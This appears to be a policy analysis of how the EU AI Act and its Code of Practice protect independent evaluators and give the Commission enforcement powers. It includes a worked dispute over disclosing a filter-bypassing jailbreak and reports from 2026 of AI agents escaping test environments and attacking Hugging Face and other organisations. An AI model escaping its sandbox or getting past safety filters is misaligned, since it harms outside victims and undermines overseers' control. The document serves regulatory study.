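### Protection for testers who publish

Measure 3.5 protects the independent evaluators to whom a signatory gives free access after release. The signatory may not retaliate against them legally or technically, for instance by suing them or closing their accounts, because of their tests or what they publish. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

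1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the provider has expressly allowed it.
2. They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as they legally can.
3. They don't intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
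4. They don't use their findings to threaten the provider, its users or others. Publishing on a timetable agreed beforehand doesn't count as a threat.
5. They follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The provider can't use this procedure to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

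#### A dispute over publication

On Wednesday, 3 February 2027, the evaluator tells the provider that a variant of the old jailbreak gets past the new filter. The evaluator found the variant in 25 hours. The 30 business days end on Wednesday, 17 March, if there are no public holidays before then.

On 1 March, the provider replies that it has to retrain the filter and won't finish until 30 April. It asks the evaluator not to publish anything before then. The evaluator wants to publish everything on 17 March, including the full prompt.

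The Code allows a longer delay for exceptional reasons, such as when disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a working prompt before the provider has fixed the flaw would probably do that. But this doesn't justify withholding the whole report, because criminals would gain little from reading that experts found a universal jailbreak in 25 hours and that the provider has known about it since 3 February. The evaluator should therefore be free to publish those facts on 17 March and keep the prompt back until the fix is ready.

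If the evaluator published early, on 1 March, it would break the fifth condition and lose its protection. If it offered to keep quiet in return for a new contract, it would break the fourth. If the evaluator published the short version on 17 March and the provider closed its account in response, the provider would break the Code.

The AI Office should also be told about the flaw. A jailbreak found in 25 hours undermines the provider's case for release, so Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its Model Report within a reasonable time. Once the provider has confirmed the update internally, it has five business days to give the Office access to the updated report.

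#### Gaps in the protection

The Code doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute about whether a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". The provider judges first, and the AI Office may disagree too late for the evaluator to warn people. The provider and evaluator would be sensible to name an arbitrator in their contract.

The ban on "legal or technical" retaliation doesn't clearly cover commercial retaliation, such as not hiring the evaluator again. The protection is part of a measure on access after release, so it may not cover a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account. Evaluators who test before release are safer relying on their contracts.

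Even an evaluator the measure covers might struggle to enforce it in court, particularly outside the EU, because the evaluator is not a party to the commitments signatories make under the Code. Repeating the promise in the contract would give the evaluator a clearer right to sue.

### Who can stop a release

Under the Code, an outside evaluator can't veto a release. The risks must be acceptable, but the provider sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them. Its framework must state whether anyone else, such as a government, influences the decision, but the Code doesn't require that anyone else does.

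The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much can depend on the provider's judgement. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released Astra anyway, relied mainly on the model's alignment, and said it wouldn't accept a further loss of monitorability. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI itself set the limit and decided when to apply it.

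#### The case for a binding verdict

Supporters of a binding outside verdict can point to the provider's conflict of interest, which competition makes worse. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, sees a clear danger that companies will release products they haven't tested enough, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

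A rule that applied to all providers would also help cautious ones. At present, a provider that postpones a release because of a bad finding may lose customers to a competitor that ignores a similar finding.

#### The case against

Evaluators can be wrong, and they often have only days to work. A false alarm could keep a useful model off the market for months. If an evaluator missed a danger, the provider could blame the evaluator for approving the model. Providers would also have more reason to choose lenient evaluators, since a strict one could block a release.

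Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes more than technical evidence. Evaluators can measure how often a model completes an attack, but that figure doesn't show how much danger the public should tolerate in return for the model's benefits. Martino Lena argues that more experts and better methods can't settle such questions by themselves. A private testing firm also has no democratic mandate to settle them.

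A provider could make an evaluator's finding binding without letting the evaluator decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, the provider could commit in its framework to postponing any release if outsiders break the safeguards in less than 100 hours, and an independent arbitrator could settle disputes about whether they had. The provider could still set the limit too low, so the regulator would need the power to challenge it.

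### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, mainly through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | How it could respond to the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the evaluator's full report and its transcripts |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts it appoints | Have its experts attack the new filter |
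| 93 | Request corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | Ask the provider to restrict the model until it fixes the flaw |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Impose a fine if the provider refused access or ignored a corrective measure |

An information request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to Mondaq. It must also warn the provider of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

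Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider offers to fix it, the Commission can make that offer legally binding instead of imposing its own solution.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum is therefore €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover below €500 million.

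Losing access to the EU market could cost a large provider more than a fine. A provider that earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU would lose about 5% of its annual turnover if it had to stop selling there for three months.

### The implementing regulation

The Act only briefly describes the Commission's access to models, which can be through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider could have disputed for months what that covers. The Commission therefore drafted detailed rules and invited comments on them from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation*. It adopted the final version on 20 July, and the rules took effect on 10 August, according to the European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

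#### Access

The European Commission's final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allows much deeper access than most outside evaluators get. The Commission can request access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during use. It can also request every level of access that the provider's employees have. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so a simple set of test questions wouldn't justify requesting the weights.

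The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed both powers in the draft. But its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), argued that the rules on access didn't go far enough. The institute wanted the rules to state explicitly that the Commission could test the model with and without its safeguards. It also wanted the length of an evaluation to depend on the model's complexity and risk, with the option of an extension.

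The final chapter on evaluations doesn't explicitly require access to a version of the model without safeguards, or enough time for each evaluation. The first omission probably matters little if the provider already has such a version, since the Commission can ask for whatever employees can use. If no such version exists, the provider might argue that it doesn't have to make one. The Commission also decides how long each evaluation lasts, and can allow plenty of time but doesn't have to.

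Uuk also asked the Commission to publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, with trade secrets removed. The chapter on evaluations does not require this, so the Commission could find a serious flaw and settle the matter with the provider without the public learning much about either.

#### Experts

The final rules keep the draft's criteria for judging an expert's independence, under which the Commission looks at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. They also add a requirement that each expert declare their interests, which Uuk had objected was missing from the draft.

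The institute also wanted to bar experts from taking jobs with providers for 12 months after their appointment. The chapter on evaluations doesn't include this ban. It lets providers object to experts who don't meet the criteria, and lets the Commission dismiss experts whose independence is in serious doubt.

The Commission normally selects experts through a public call, and can use the call to build a standing list. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel as experts directly, which should help in an emergency.

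#### Urgent measures and fines

If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. A bad test or audit result can therefore stop a release even if the provider considers the risk acceptable, but only if the Commission learns of it in time.

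Uuk wanted the rules to confirm that interim measures can also apply to models already on sale, and to allow such measures after proceedings have begun. The final article on interim measures still refers only to the period before proceedings. Coverage of models already on sale is less of a problem, because keeping models off the market is only one example of what the Commission can order.

Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must tell the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The provider also has the right to see the documents behind those findings, with other parties' business secrets removed.

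### Enforcement so far

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on providers to grant access to their models voluntarily. In May, the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer to open access to its cybersecurity model but had not yet discussed access with Anthropic, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*.

In July 2026, models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, which gave the Office its first big case. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI,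 Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler probably had better information, because his firm represents AI providers.

One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung.

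Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Citing Euronews, she adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office considered insufficient.

In November, Virkkunen said the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her claim goes further than the AI Office's own reading of Article 55.

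#### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discussed whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during a test. The Act covers testing in real-world conditions but excludes other research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think the incidents fall outside it.

A Commission official disagreed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

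This makes practical sense, since an attack harms its victims just as much when the attacker is still in testing. But it is harder to defend as a reading of the Act, because an accidental escape doesn't obviously count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model were already on sale when its agents escaped.

The Code doesn't fully solve the problem, although signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's development. The Code exists to help providers comply with the Act, so if the Act didn't apply to a test, the Commission would probably struggle to fine a signatory for breaking the Code during that test.

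#### Further questions

On 9 October, the European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them, ECO reports.

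Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests. She described information requests as the first step, after which the Commission could open investigations.

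As far as public reports show, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, ordered corrective measures or fined a provider under these rules by early December 2026. The AI Office's powers had been in effect for only four months, and it has few staff for the amount it must examine. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July, the EU announced 38 additional staff for the Office and a tool for employees of AI companies to report violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

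#### Hungary's proposal

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. These teams could spot a problem during training, months before it appeared in a Model Report. They would also work for the regulator, so they wouldn't depend on a provider to renew their contract.

The Commission can demand employee-level access, but only for an evaluation under Article 92. A permanent team of inspectors at a company would probably need either the company's consent or a new law. It would also need many more experts than the AI Office can spare. Some of its staff would have to rotate, because inspectors who share an office with a company's engineers for years may become reluctant to criticise them.
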